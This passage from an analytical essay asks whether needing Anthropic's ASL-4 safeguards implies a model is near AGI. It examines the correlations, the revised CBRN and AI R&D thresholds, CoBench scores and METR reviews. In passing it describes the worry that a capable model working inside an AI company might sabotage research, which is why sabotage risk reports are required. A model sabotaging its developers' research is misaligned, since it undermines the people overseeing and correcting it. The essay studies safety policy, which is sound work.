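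Even a high correlation leaves many pairs of models in the wrong order. Suppose that general ability and dangerous knowledge both follow the usual bell curve and have a correlation of *ρ*. The chance that the more able of two randomly chosen models also has more dangerous knowledge is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

If the correlation were 0.9, a figure invented for illustration, about 86% of pairs would be in the right order. About one pair in seven would be in the wrong order, even though most researchers would call that correlation very strong.

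The correlation is also likely to be weaker among the leading models, which are the ones that might need ASL-4. Height predicts success at basketball quite well among all adults, but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Studies of language models often include very weak models along with strong ones, which makes the correlation look higher in the same way. If general ability among the leading models varies only *k* times as much as in the whole group, and everything else that affects dangerous knowledge varies as much as before, the correlation among the leading models is

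$$r = \frac{\rho k}{\sqrt{\rho^2 k^2 + 1 - \rho^2}}$$

If *ρ* is 0.9 and *k* is 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.53. General ability would then be a rather poor guide to which of two leading models was more dangerous.

Even if the levels correlate strongly with general ability, people decide where the thresholds lie and can move them without any change in a model's ability. Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic accepted that its models might significantly help such attackers, but judged that they did not meet the new threshold.

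This matters for ASL-4 because the threshold for new weapons is the rough successor to CBRN-4, for which Anthropic had expected to require ASL-4. Under the old wording, the company might well have struggled to rule out that its 2026 models had crossed the threshold. Changing the wording did not change how intelligent the models were. Anthropic explained that the new wording more closely matched the threat it was worried about, and that may be right. Mowshowitz is more sceptical, and expects AI companies to adjust or get round a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

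### Why the thresholds for AI research are the best case

The thresholds for automating AI research come closest to measuring general intelligence. AI research involves programming, mathematics, reading, planning experiments, interpreting results and explaining them to colleagues. A system that could do all of this without help would be good at a large part of the work people do at a computer. It could also speed up the development of its successors, so other abilities might soon follow.

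In Anthropic's policy of March 2025, a model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who worked remotely. It reached AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the yearly growth in the effective computation behind the best AI model in the world. Anthropic estimated this growth at about 35 times a year between 2018 and 2024. The figure combines growth of 4.2 times in computing power, 2.8 times from better algorithms and 3 times from improvements made after training. AI R&D-5 called for two years of such progress in a single year, so the yearly growth would have to be

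$$35^2 = 1{,}225$$

Anthropic rounded this to 1,000. Doubling the pace of progress thus means squaring the yearly growth.

The AI R&D thresholds and the security levels they required have different numbers, which matters for the claim about AGI. AI R&D-4, which described a system that could do everything a junior researcher at an AI company does, required ASL-3 security. Many people would be willing to call such a system "near-AGI". For AI R&D, security of at least ASL-4 was required only at AI R&D-5, when AI was already transforming the pace of its own development. Many people would place that stage after AGI.

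The level of security Anthropic required depended more on the kind of danger than on how capable the model was. Its reason for relaxing the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 helps explain why a system as capable as AI R&D-4 needed only ASL-3 security. Security standards protect against theft, but the main worry at AI R&D-4 was that a model working inside the company might sabotage research there. Stronger protection against foreign spies would do little to prevent that, so Anthropic also asked for a written case on misalignment.

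Even people who followed the policy closely apparently wrote ASL-4 when they meant AI R&D-4. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) includes a statement in Anthropic's voice that refers to "our AI Safety Level 4 threshold for autonomous AI R&D". Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic expected to treat future models as ASL-4 with respect to autonomy.

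Anthropic determined in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. Because that judgement had become so subjective, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for every leading model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A clear rise in capability was therefore enough to require a report, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

### The 2026 threshold

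The current policy has a single threshold for AI research, which a company can reach in two ways. It reaches the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. This is much harder than replacing one junior researcher, because it includes the senior staff who decide what the company works on. The company also reaches the threshold if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or it expects the pace to double, probably because of AI's own contribution, and the trend looks likely to lead to even faster progress.

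In Anthropic's example of the second route, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year. Together they produce ninefold progress, and doubling the pace would produce 81-fold progress in the same time. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, since twice as much research does not necessarily bring twice as much progress. Anthropic treats a doubled pace as an early warning. According to Mowshowitz, the company is most worried about AI research speeding itself up until effective computation grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a year.

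The first route tests an ability of the models, and Anthropic has a benchmark for it. CoBench asks a model to find the cause of problems that the company's researchers have already solved, leaving out those that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would correspond to a model that could fully replace its research staff. Mowshowitz compares the scores from the August 2026 Risk Report:

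| Model | CoBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8 |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3 |
| Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally | 62.8 |

These results fit poorly with reading the levels as a scale of general intelligence. Model 2 beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 points on CoBench, but by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number for general ability. Mowshowitz reckons that 1.5 points is about a month of normal progress. Mythos 5 also scored lower on CoBench than the older Mythos Preview, even though the test leaves out the problems that Mythos Preview finds easy. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic did not give Model 2 the broad training of its public models because it wanted the model for internal work. If so, a company can make a model much better at AI research, the ability that seemed most likely to track general intelligence,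 without making it much more intelligent in general.

The second route depends on more than the model's capability. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI is greatly speeding up research but overall progress is steady or slowing. Two laboratories could therefore use identical AI models, each of which doubles the pace of progress, and get different results. If the first laboratory's supply of computing power is growing as usual, its progress is twice as fast as before and it may have crossed the threshold. If a chip shortage has halved the second laboratory's pace, the AI only brings it back to normal, and that laboratory has not crossed the threshold.

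Outside reviewers disagreed with Anthropic about how close it was to the early-warning threshold for AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. Some of its clearest tests could no longer detect improvements because the models were already scoring near the top. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated the speed-up in AI research at Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz objected when Anthropic did not treat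 the threshold as crossed for Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic's statements that November were hard to reconcile. It did not treat the threshold as crossed in the Mythos 5.2 system card, but in the stock-market filing that FutureSearch's forecasters considered, it said it had met the threshold because of expected progress. The policy allows this because the company only has to "observe or expect" a doubling. Anthropic did not announce a higher ASL as a result.

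### Needing ASL-4 for weapons alone

Under the 2025 policy, a model could also have needed ASL-4 even if it were useless for AI research, since reaching CBRN-4 alone would probably have required it. CBRN-4 described a model that could help a team with the skills of new PhD biologists approach the work of a world-class state weapons programme. The 2026 version describes a model that could fill the role of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists on a team that already has millions of dollars and recent PhDs.

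Such a model would need deep knowledge of biology and good scientific judgement. It would not need to negotiate a contract, manage staff or write software for a bank, because the team would already have those skills or not need them. Suppose a model trained mainly on biology and chemistry became better than nearly every specialist at designing new agents but remained mediocre at most other work. It would need ASL-4 safeguards but would still be far from AGI on any definition that requires competence at most intellectual tasks.

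Nobody has built such a model, and doing so may be hard because scientific judgement probably draws on reasoning that is useful in many fields. The leading language models have improved at many things together. But a model could also have needed ASL-4 without reaching CBRN-4, if poor tests or an unlucky result in one field had left Anthropic unable to rule that threshold out.

### Which version of the claim survives

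A model could have needed ASL-4 without being close to AGI, either because of weapons risks alone or because Anthropic couldn't rule out a danger. A model that needed ASL-4 because it had reached AI R&D-5 might already have been well past AGI.

The reverse claim, that any AGI would need ASL-4, is stronger, but it depends on the definition of AGI. Under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's permissive definition, the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, and Claude 2 was at ASL-2. Under Legg's definition, an AI that could do what a typical person can do might not be able to do a junior AI researcher's job, and even if it could, that job called only for ASL-3 security. The claim becomes plausible under OpenAI's definition, which requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Such an AI could probably take over most AI research, and a company could run many copies of it day and night.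 Progress might well double, which would have required ASL-4 security under the 2025 policy. But a shortage of computing power could hold progress back, so the claim is likely rather than certain.

The evidence best supports a more modest claim, that the first model to need ASL-4 would probably have been among the most generally able models of its time. General ability and dangerous knowledge tend to rise together, Anthropic's levels and coding scores were in the same order in 34 of 36 pairs, and the company treats a jump in overall ability as a reason to look again at the risks. It is reasonable to expect a model that needs ASL-4 to be very capable, but how close it is to AGI would depend on which threshold it had reached, or which one Anthropic had failed to rule out.
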